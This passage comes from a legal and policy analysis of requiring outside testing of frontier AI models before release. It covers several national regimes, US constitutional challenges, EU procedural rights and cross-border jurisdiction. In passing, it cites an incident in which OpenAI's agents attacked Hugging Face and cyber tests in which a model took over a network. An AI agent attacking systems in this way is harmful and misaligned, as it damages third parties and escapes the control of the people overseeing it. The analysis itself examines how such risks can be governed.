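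Other frontier models would need a licence if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that four Chinese models had passed the parameter threshold by late October, but none was thought to have passed the compute threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

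The ministries announced the bans and licences as a draft, but a duty to register exports took effect immediately. The final list had apparently not been published by early December.

The proposal seems to have affected developers already. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot released models in November with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, though it may have had commercial reasons too.

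The ban is a strong incentive to remove a dangerous capability, but a weak form of evaluation. Someone has to measure a model's success rate before anybody can say it is too high, and ChinaTalk notes that exporters must sometimes judge for themselves whether to register a transfer. The ban also wouldn't stop a company from offering the same model inside China. If Chinese developers publish fewer weights, outsiders will find it harder to test their models without permission, which the British institute could do with Z.AI's GLM-5.2.

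### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU's duties for frontier AI models had applied since August 2025, and California's since the start of January. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* nonetheless reports that officials believed the Korean law was the first to place safety duties on frontier AI.

The duties in Article 32 of South Korea's AI law apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet further risk-based criteria. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the ministry's draft rules, which require the developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. In December 2025, the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea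 sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

In January the government believed that no model in the world met the criteria. That may have changed, because Colville writes that GPT-6 Astra used about 10^26 operations. But if the estimates are right, the Chinese models all fall below the threshold, including those that can compete with American models. The same models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

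South Korea's AI Framework Act has developers assess their own systems and submit the results, and doesn't require external testing. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the ministry planned to offer consulting and money to companies that seek voluntary safety certification. The Act also gives the Korean AI Safety Institute a legal basis, so the country has a public body that could do the testing if the legislature required it.

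Enforcement is weak for now. The ministry can investigate companies, and violations that can lead to a fine include refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a required domestic representative, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with at least €15 million under the EU's AI Act. The ministry is also holding off on fines and investigations for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

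The grace period gives companies time to learn a new law, and so far few models, if any, fall under Article 32. But it also means that nobody outside a company is likely to check its risk assessment until at least January 2027.

South Korean legislators proposed nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between late June and early August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from Kim Sung-won and nine other members, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. In November the presidential AI strategy committee decided that the government should generally amend existing laws, including the Basic Act, before writing new ones. The exception is defence and security, which the Act does not cover and which will get a separate law, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서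 확정*. Rules on testing for cyber or weapons risks could end up in either the amended laws or the new one.

### Japan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to help the country develop and use AI. The Act sets no compute threshold and does not require testing. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't. When AI infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and give the companies involved guidance or advice.

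Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, has published guides on how to evaluate and red-team AI systems. The guides are voluntary, and a developer that follows them can use its own staff or hire someone else.

This approach may work better in Japan than elsewhere, since large Japanese companies tend to take official guidance seriously. Japan also gives up little oversight of domestic developers by relying on guidance, because few frontier models come from there. But Japanese people use many foreign models, and the Act does not let the government require developers to submit them for evaluation before they are released in Japan.

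### Singapore and India

Singapore's testing programme is voluntary and mostly covers finished products. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a government-founded body, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testers. They checked, for example, whether an application gave reliable answers in the setting where people would use it. Such tests help a hospital decide whether to trust a chatbot, but they provide little evidence about whether the underlying model could help an attacker.

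In March 2024, India's technology ministry went much further, telling platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. The ministry had not explained what would count as enough testing, so officials would have had to decide case by case.

### Who must test before release?

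| Country | Must someone other than the developer test the model? | For which risks? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not by the published rules, but officials review the provider's assessment and may question the model | Mainly content | Binding for most public chatbots; the detailed standard is recommended |
| South Korea | No; the developer assesses its own model and reports the results | Safety risks of very large models | Binding, but with fines generally suspended until at least January 2027 |
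| Japan | No | None specified | Guidance, under a law without penalties |
| Singapore | No | Mostly the reliability of applications | Voluntary programme |
| India | No | None since the ministry dropped its 2024 request | No duty |

None of these countries requires outside testing of a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. China comes closest to requiring outside testing of any kind, and could probably extend its system more easily than the others. Its officials can already delay a public AI service, so it could add cyber or biological tests by changing a standard. But staff who judge answers against a list of forbidden topics could not run such tests, so China would need specialists like those at its state-backed laboratories. It would also have to decide how to handle models that companies use only internally or release as weights.

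## What legal rights can a developer invoke against compulsory testing?

A government that compels outside testing should expect lawsuits. No court appears to have ruled on a duty to let outsiders test a frontier model, so both sides would have to rely on cases from other industries, such as those about junkyards, pesticides, hotels and drug prices. In the United States, a developer would probably argue that the duty violates free speech, amounts to an unreasonable search, takes property without payment, or exceeds the agency's powers. A developer could also raise the first three arguments against state laws. In the EU, a developer would find it harder to refuse a test but has detailed procedural rights.

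### Making a developer describe its risks

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to censor. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use, including strict and intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny, which normally applies to commercial speech such as advertising, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.

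The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), under which a government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state make him add that they might still owe court costs.

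In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this standard to a California law that required some pregnancy centres to post notices about state-funded abortions, because the Court considered abortion a controversial topic. Companies now argue that even a factual statement is controversial if people dispute the subject. Courts have blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists disagree at least as much about catastrophic risks from AI.

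The ruling that should worry legislators most is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). It concerned a California law that made large social media companies report twice a year on how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with each. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reports revealed a company's opinions on contested political questions. They were therefore not commercial speech, and strict scrutiny applied. California did not argue that the law could pass that test. The same court also blocked a law that made online services report on risks to children, because it required them to "opine on" those risks.

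A duty to assess in writing whether a model could cause a catastrophe looks similar. But the Ninth Circuit was more favorable to the government in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025). Oregon makes drug companies report costs, profits and the reasons for a price rise when an expensive drug goes up by 10% or more in a year. The majority treated this as commercial speech about a particular product and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea dissented in part because he thought making a company explain its pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech.

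Under the majority's approach, a duty to report test results should survive, because a result such as "the model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts" is a fact about a product. A law that requires a judgement, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable", is easier to challenge. The Supreme Court may change the rule, however. The drug companies have asked it to review the case, and in June 2026 it invited the federal government's views. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) says the Court does this in only about a dozen cases a term.

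The first case about AI disclosure is also unfinished. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI sued to stop it. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*. He also said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI's appeal was pending in July, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argued that large companies monopolise information about their models and that transparency laws let users make informed decisions.

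A government's best reply to a free-speech objection is that a test need not make the developer say anything. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a law that cut off federal funds unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court held that giving recruiters access is conduct rather than speech, and that the schools remained free to criticise the military. By the same reasoning, a developer that lets in an evaluator does not endorse the evaluator's report. The objection becomes stronger the more documents the developer has to write itself.

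### Is releasing a model speech?

If a model is speech, a ban on releasing it until testers have finished is a prior restraint, which means the government stops publication in advance. Courts rarely allow this. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which instruct a machine and mean little to a human reader. In the closest precedent, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. A district court and then a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, but the panel limited its reasoning to code that people use to communicate ideas. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the panel's opinion,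 so it is not binding.

The First Amendment argument is stronger for a model's outputs than for its weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat outputs as the user's speech, and the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. But in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights or outputs are protected.

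A developer could also argue that a test it must pass forces it to change what its model says, much as a newspaper would object if officials made it rewrite its articles until they passed a test. Mark and Scher take this argument seriously because training a model to behave well on one subject can unintentionally change its answers about others.

The strength of a developer's free speech claim depends largely on what the test measures. If testers check whether a model can break into a network, the government can argue that it is regulating what software does. Courts have upheld limits on software on this ground, including a ban on distributing code that defeats copy protection on DVDs. But strict scrutiny may apply if testers check whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen, because the rule then targets the content of the model's answers.

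Even then, the government might win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this ruling would help justify controls on biological weapons, but that some courts might find loss of control too abstract. They wrote that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that gives the government a concrete example to show a judge.

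A licensing system can also restrict speech lawfully if it has proper safeguards. The Supreme Court developed these safeguards largely in cases about film censors and business licences. Mark and Scher list them as clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A rule does not need all of them if the court finds that it is unrelated to the content of speech.

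### Could inspectors enter without a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers businesses as well as homes. Inspectors normally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without suspecting a violation, by showing that the inspection follows a reasonable plan.

"Closely regulated" industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search because someone who enters a closely regulated trade expects less privacy. It allowed warrantless inspections of such businesses only if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law limits their time, place and scope.

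*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow the exception is. The Supreme Court struck down, 5–4, a city ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand. The Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It said that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public, and that ordinary licensing rules do not make an industry closely regulated.

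No court has decided whether AI development is a fifth closely regulated industry, but it probably does not qualify today because American developers still face few binding rules, most of them about disclosure. A federal statute with detailed safety rules might change that. The British institute's cyber tests are good evidence of a significant risk, and a long history of regulation is not essential. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Supreme Court observed that requiring such a history would prevent a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, from ever qualifying.

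A testing law need not rely on the exception. *Patel* requires only that a business be able to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. An agency could therefore send an order that names the model, the tests and the dates, and the developer could challenge it before complying. Surprise matters much less for a model that a company plans to release next month than for a junkyard, where the owner can move a stolen car overnight. If officials fear that a company will delete its records of an accident, they can ask a judge for a warrant.

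### Trade secrets and leaked weights

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected that the Environmental Protection Agency could publish its safety data and use them in considering rivals' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the outcome depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing secrets submitted in that period could be a taking. After 1978, the law specified how the agency might use companies' data, so a company that still applied for permission to sell a pesticide had accepted those terms.

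A government would therefore do well to set its rules before developers build the models they cover. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that AB 2013 applies retroactively to models released since January 2022, which could strengthen xAI's claim. But xAI has struggled to show that it would lose a secret. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that dataset details could be trade secrets but criticised the company's "generalized, abstract" pleading. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

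A developer's best answer to *Monsanto* is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government had demanded part of farmers' raisin crops. The Supreme Court said that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property, and distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A developer would argue that a chatbot is an ordinary product like raisins, while the government would argue that a model able to attack hospitals is hazardous like a pesticide. The government's comparison is the better one for the most capable models, but it is weaker for a law that covers ordinary products.

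The Oregon drug case also helps the government. The state can publish a company's trade secrets if the public interest requires it, but by 2023 companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets and the state had apparently published none. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that any such publication would be a taking. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, the companies are petitioning the Supreme Court to decide whether firms in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect protection for their secrets. The answer would matter to AI developers if Congress regulated them heavily.

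A confidential test takes less from a developer than publication does, because the developer keeps its model and can still sell it. Requiring the developer to let testers into its building is also unlikely to count as a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken growers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, but said that health and safety inspections generally would not be takings.

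The larger risk is that somebody steals the weights from the government. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management revealed that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people, including files from security clearance checks. If hackers took a model from an agency, the developer could lose most of the model's value in a day. It is unclear whether that loss would count as a taking. Courts usually look for a deliberate government act or its foreseeable result. They treat carelessness as a matter for negligence law, which allows only limited claims against the US government.

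Testers can avoid most of this danger by working on the developer's own computers. A statute could allow the transfer of weights only when a test requires it, and promise compensation if they leak. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would let the Energy Department demand the weights, would be more open to challenge. But courts rarely stop a programme when compensation is available, so even a developer with a good claim would usually get money afterwards rather than a halt to testing.

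### Why an agency needs clear authority

An agency has only the powers Congress gives it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to move electricity generation away from coal because the agency lacked "clear congressional authorization" for such a consequential decision. This requirement is known as the major questions doctrine. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the court held that judges must decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency.

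A federal agency that made every frontier developer submit its models would almost certainly face the argument that it lacked the legal authority to do so. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to restrict frontier models in general. The American AI institute is part of NIST, whose founding statute lets it develop standards and support voluntary ones but not punish anyone for ignoring them. Other agencies could probably test AI in their own fields, as the Food and Drug Administration can for medical devices. The Defense Production Act might support reporting requirements but is a poor basis for holding back a release.

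Congress can remedy this with a statute. It need not list every test, but it should make clear that the agency can demand access to a model and, if Congress wants, delay its release. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, because it cannot hand over its power to make laws, though courts have seldom enforced this limit. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company did much of the work, partly because the government agency kept the final say. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers should therefore survive a similar challenge if officials make the binding decisions. A law that let a private evaluator block a release on its own would be more vulnerable.

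Even with authority from Congress, an agency can take months to issue a rule. According to Mark and Scher, a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in a White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. Those stages can total seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. The British institute's cyber range went from challenging to too easy in about that long. Congress could specify in the statute which harms the tests must cover and exempt changes to the tests from parts of this process.

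### When the government is the customer

Several objections weaken or disappear if a government makes testing a condition of its contracts, as Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed. A company that wants the contract consents to the inspection, so it has no real Fourth Amendment claim. It also hands over its secrets in exchange for business, which makes a taking hard to prove.

Recent cases about drug prices support this. Drug companies argued that Medicare's price negotiation programme used economic pressure to make them give up their rights to speech, property and due process. According to Brach Eichler's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program Challenges* (2026), lower courts rejected the speech and property arguments, and in May the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeals. That refusal sets no precedent, but if selling to Medicare,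 with its tens of millions of patients, counts as voluntary, selling a chatbot to a federal department surely does too.

The objection about agency power is weaker when testing is a condition of a government contract, but it still applies. A 1949 statute lets the president set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. When Joe Biden relied on it to require that contractors' employees get vaccinated against COVID-19, several courts blocked the requirement because they thought he was using contracts to regulate public health. Requiring tests of a model that an agency is about to buy is much closer to ordinary purchasing, but requiring tests of everything the company makes would look more like regulation.

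The speech objection is similarly limited when testing is a condition of a government contract. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that took federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the funded programme. An agency also generally cannot cancel a contract to punish a company for criticising it. A condition that tests the purchased model for specific dangers, and applies equally to every bidder, should survive a speech challenge, though a developer can still avoid the testing by giving up the contract.

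### Rights in the European Union

EU law already gives the Commission the power to test models, so a provider there would mostly challenge how the Commission uses that power. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and the right to property, including intellectual property (Article 17). Under Article 52, the EU can limit these rights by law if the limit respects their essence and is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary.

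The Court of Justice gives legislators wide discretion to limit the freedom to conduct a business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), it upheld a rule requiring a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let rivals show short extracts and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access. A provider that challenged the AI Act's whole testing system would therefore probably fail, but it would have a better chance against a single demand, such as a request for a copy of the weights when the Commission could run the same test on the provider's computers.

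Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities and the people who work for them to keep a provider's trade secrets and source code confidential, subject to narrow exceptions. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers. They must also protect the data against hackers and delete any they no longer need. If the Commission broke these rules, the provider could claim damages. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for failing to protect the identity of Stanley Adams, who had informed on the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, but halved his damages because he had also been careless.

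Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's rules on product safety inspections. The Commission must give exact reasons for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to present its views before acting. In an urgent case it can act at once, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

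A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, normally within two months, and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They are more cautious about complex technical assessments and tend to look for clear errors, so a provider that merely disagrees with the Commission's evaluators would probably lose. Suing does not suspend the decision, so the provider has to hand over the model unless it persuades a judge that doing so before the ruling would cause serious and irreparable harm. A credible risk of leaked weights might be enough to show this.

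The EU courts have not yet decided how these rules apply to an Article 92 evaluation, including whether a provider can challenge a request for access immediately or must first refuse and be fined.

### Writing a law that survives

Legislators can draft the law to meet many of these objections. Published criteria help most against the claim that officials are censoring a company they dislike, but they also help under the ordinary American rule that an agency must not act arbitrarily. The classified benchmark in Trump's June order is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but it would be hard to defend if failing it blocked a release. An agency that published its criteria but kept the test questions secret could let a developer's security-cleared lawyers see the questions during a dispute.

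A deadline would meet the requirement of a prompt decision, but it is unclear how short it must be. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court found 50 to 57 days too long for Chicago's film censors to take before court proceedings began. The American AI Security Act would allow the NSA up to 60 days. A court might accept this because testing a model takes much longer than watching a film, but a legislator who wanted to be safe would let the developer go to a judge during the review.

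Limits on how officials use a developer's data strengthen the government's defense against both search and property claims. The law should bar officials from giving a developer's secrets to rivals, using them to build a government model, or keeping them after the test. Article 78 of the EU AI Act is a reasonable template. Testers should also avoid reading customers' conversations unless the test requires it, because customers have their own privacy rights.

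Someone other than the official who wants the test should hear the developer's objections. The FRONTIER Act does not meet this standard, because the Commerce Secretary would both issue a provisional order and hear the developer's challenge to it. Mark and Scher consider due process a minor risk for a licensing law, but they advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

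On appeal, the government should have to prove its case, which is hard to reconcile with proposals to make developers prove that their models are safe. If a court treats a model as speech, a law that blocks any model not proven safe will be hard to defend, while one that requires officials to demonstrate a specific danger has a good chance of being upheld.

A testing law that imposes fines needs to give developers a way to contest them in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. In June 2026, however, it upheld the Federal Communications Commission's penalty system against a similar challenge, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The statute behind that system lets a company refuse to pay and have a trial when the government sues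 to collect. A testing law that copied this would be safer from legal challenge than one that let an agency collect $1 million a day on its own authority.

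## Which government has jurisdiction over a developer?

A developer that fights a testing order on constitutional grounds still accepts that the government has some authority over it, but a developer based abroad may not. Companies can incorporate in one country, do their research in another, and train and sell their models elsewhere. Several governments may therefore claim authority over the same model, and a government with a good claim may still have no way to enforce it.

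### When a state may regulate a foreign company

International law generally requires a real connection between a state and whatever it regulates.

Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. A state can make rules for anything that happens inside its borders, including a foreign company's sales. If a developer sells a model in Paris, French and EU law can set conditions for the sale, even if the company has never employed anyone in France.

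Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States forbids its companies to bribe foreign officials, for example, and Congress could make an American developer submit a model trained overseas for evaluation. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice treated a company as Canadian because it had incorporated and kept its registered office in Canada, although Belgium said most of the shareholders were Belgian.

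The effects doctrine, which comes mainly from competition law, lets a government apply its law to conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home. In 2017, in a case about the chipmaker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that EU competition rules can apply to foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. If a model running in Texas hacked a hospital in Seoul, South Korea could easily meet a test like this. The test would be harder to meet before any attack, because a risk is not obviously an "immediate" effect.

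Finally, a state can protect its vital interests, such as its security and currency, against foreigners acting abroad. Governments have used this principle against spies and counterfeiters. The principle might support a rule for models that can break into defence networks, but if it covered every capable model, almost any state could regulate any developer.

These grounds overlap, and no general rule of international law ranks them. A developer may therefore have to obey several governments at once.

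### From making a rule to enforcing it

A state's power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) extends much further than its power to enforce them (enforcement jurisdiction). The classic case is the *Lotus* (1927). A French ship sank a Turkish one on the high seas, and Turkey arrested the French officer on watch after his ship reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute him, because no rule of international law forbade it and the offence had taken effect on a Turkish ship. But the court said that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission.

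The European Commission can apply the AI Act to a model from California, but its officials cannot legally enter the developer's laboratory without the US government's consent. The company's invitation may not be enough. Switzerland, for instance, makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without authorisation. The law is unsettled on whether an official in Brussels who logs in to a Californian server is exercising power in California. This question may arise for the Commission because its rules let it demand access to a provider's host computers.

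A government can avoid the problem by giving orders to a company under its jurisdiction. After a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, Congress passed a law in 2018 that requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they keep it. A testing law could similarly require any developer with a local office to provide the model to the testers.

A government can also make foreign inspections a condition of access to its market. For years, China did not let American regulators inspect the Chinese firms that audit companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges if China kept refusing. China consented in August 2022, but only because its refusal had put those listings at risk. That autumn, American inspectors examined audit files in Hong Kong.

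Collecting a fine abroad is difficult because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's public penalties. The European Commission can enforce a fine through the courts of EU member states, which works well against a company with money or property there.

### Where is a model "developed"?

The UK government's statement from Bletchley gives governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries" but does not define that phrase, which has at least five possible meanings. A footnote extends "countries" to international organisations acting within their powers, so both France and the EU would have a role in testing a French model.

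The place of incorporation is the easiest basis for jurisdiction to check, and it sometimes gives a government influence over a developer. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation, and in 2025 Delaware's attorney general obtained safety conditions before letting the company restructure. But a company may have few staff where it is incorporated, and it can change its place of incorporation mostly with paperwork. When Burger King became part of a Canadian company in 2014, it kept its offices in Miami.

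A headquarters test bases jurisdiction on where the people who decide whether to train and release a model work, since they could obey an order to stop. Moving them is more disruptive but possible. Manus, a Chinese AI company, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but the Chinese government still opened a review when Meta agreed to buy it, so the move did not free Manus from Chinese oversight. The test is also ambiguous for groups of companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California.

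Research staff are probably the hardest to move, because they have families, visas and other job offers. They also know the most about the model, which makes their location useful to an inspector. But a large developer has researchers in several countries, so basing jurisdiction on where they work would often put one model under several governments.

A training data centre is large and fixed, so the government where it stands can send inspectors or cut off its power. However, a developer can rent one almost anywhere. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that a White House official said Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used advanced chips in Thailand. If jurisdiction depended on where a model was trained, Thailand might have had to ensure that outsiders tested Kimi K3. Renting abroad has become harder for Chinese companies since the US Commerce Department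 tightened its rules on leasing computing power to them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites reports that this has left data centres in Asia with spare capacity and that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has delayed releases. The country that supplies the chips may therefore have more influence over training than the country that hosts it.

The location of the weights shows which government could seize the model. But it is the easiest of the five criteria to change, because a company can copy the weights to another country in hours and keep several copies at once. This criterion is useless for a model with open weights.

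A legislature that wants to prevent developers from avoiding its jurisdiction should use more than one criterion. It could cover any developer that has its headquarters, a substantial research team or a large training run in the country. Countries' jurisdictions would overlap, but governments can agree on who tests first, whereas a model outside every country's definition may not be tested at all.

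### A worked example

Suppose a company incorporated in Delaware has its researchers in London. It trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations in a data centre in the Gulf and plans to sell it in Paris and Seoul but not in the United States.

| Government | Threshold | Result at 2 × 10^26 | Result at 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 | Company must evaluate the model; Commission can test it | Same |
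| South Korea | At least 10^26, plus risk criteria | Company assesses its own model and reports, if it meets the criteria | No frontier duties |
| US federal government | A secret cyber benchmark | Can ask for a test | Can ask for a test |
| California and, from January 2027, New York | More than 10^26; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Disclosure, but only if the company has a sufficient link to the state | None |
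| United Kingdom | None | Can ask for a test | Can ask for a test |
| Gulf state | None known | No known duty | No known duty |

EU law is the first to apply. The training run passes the EU threshold when it is 5% complete and the Korean threshold when it is half complete. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission should therefore hear about the model well before its release.

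It is less clear whether the European Commission could then insist on testing the model. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market. But the Commission says that if it rejects a provider's claim that a model poses no systemic risk, the obligations apply from when the model reached the compute threshold, which could be months before release. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

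South Korea could require a report before the launch but not an outside test. The people who understand the model are in Britain, but no British law requires them to show it to AISI. If Parliament passed such a law, it would be unusually easy to enforce, because British officials could visit the office without asking another government.

The Gulf state where the computers are located could shut them down, though it might not be able to read encrypted weights. In 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would give up some of this authority by letting certain data centres operate under the laws of a foreign state.

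The United States has no statute that requires a test, but it may have the most influence in practice. The company is American, and the chips in the data centre probably are too. Exporting such chips to the Gulf usually requires a licence, and Washington can attach conditions to it. In June 2026 it also made Anthropic cut off two models, probably by using export controls. Rozenshtein thinks those controls apply most clearly to model weights, but this company's weights have never been in the United States, so the argument is weaker here than it was for Anthropic.

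So no government in the example has a clear legal power to require an outside test before release. The Commission comes closest to having that power, and the United States could probably get a test by pressing the developer to agree to one.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the company used 5 × 10^25 operations, it would still be at five times the EU's threshold but at only half of South Korea's and California's, so it would no longer have a frontier developer's duties in South Korea.

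If the company only used the model internally, South Korea would probably have no claim to jurisdiction, because the company would have no Korean customers. Whether EU law applied would depend on what the model was used for. Using it to run a service for French customers might count as placing it on the market, because the European Commission includes internal use that is essential for providing a service to others. Using it in London to design the next model could probably count as research.

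California's SB 53 does better on this point because it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law would not help in this example because the company has no link to California, and a summary is no substitute for a test. Only a government with authority over the company's offices or computers could therefore realistically send in testers.

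If the company released the model's weights for anyone to download, the EU's rules would still apply. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include making it available through a public repository. Developers of open models are normally exempt from some duties, such as appointing an EU representative, but not when the model has systemic risk. South Korea's duties would probably apply too if the release affected the country's market or users. But neither government could recall the downloaded copies, so testing would have to happen before the weights went online.

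### How market states reach foreign developers

A market state is a country where people use a foreign model. It cannot easily inspect the developer's offices, so it regulates the sale.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is in the EU or "in a third country". This makes most arguments about where a company developed its model irrelevant. Under Article 54, a foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has done the required paperwork and evaluations, keeps the technical documents for ten years, and answers the AI Office's reasoned requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

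The representative gives the Commission a contact and possibly an early warning. The representative need not hold the weights, so having one does not give the Commission access to the model. The Act also has no provision requiring a representative to pay the provider's fines. A small firm that checks a frontier developer's compliance also depends on what the developer chooses to show it.

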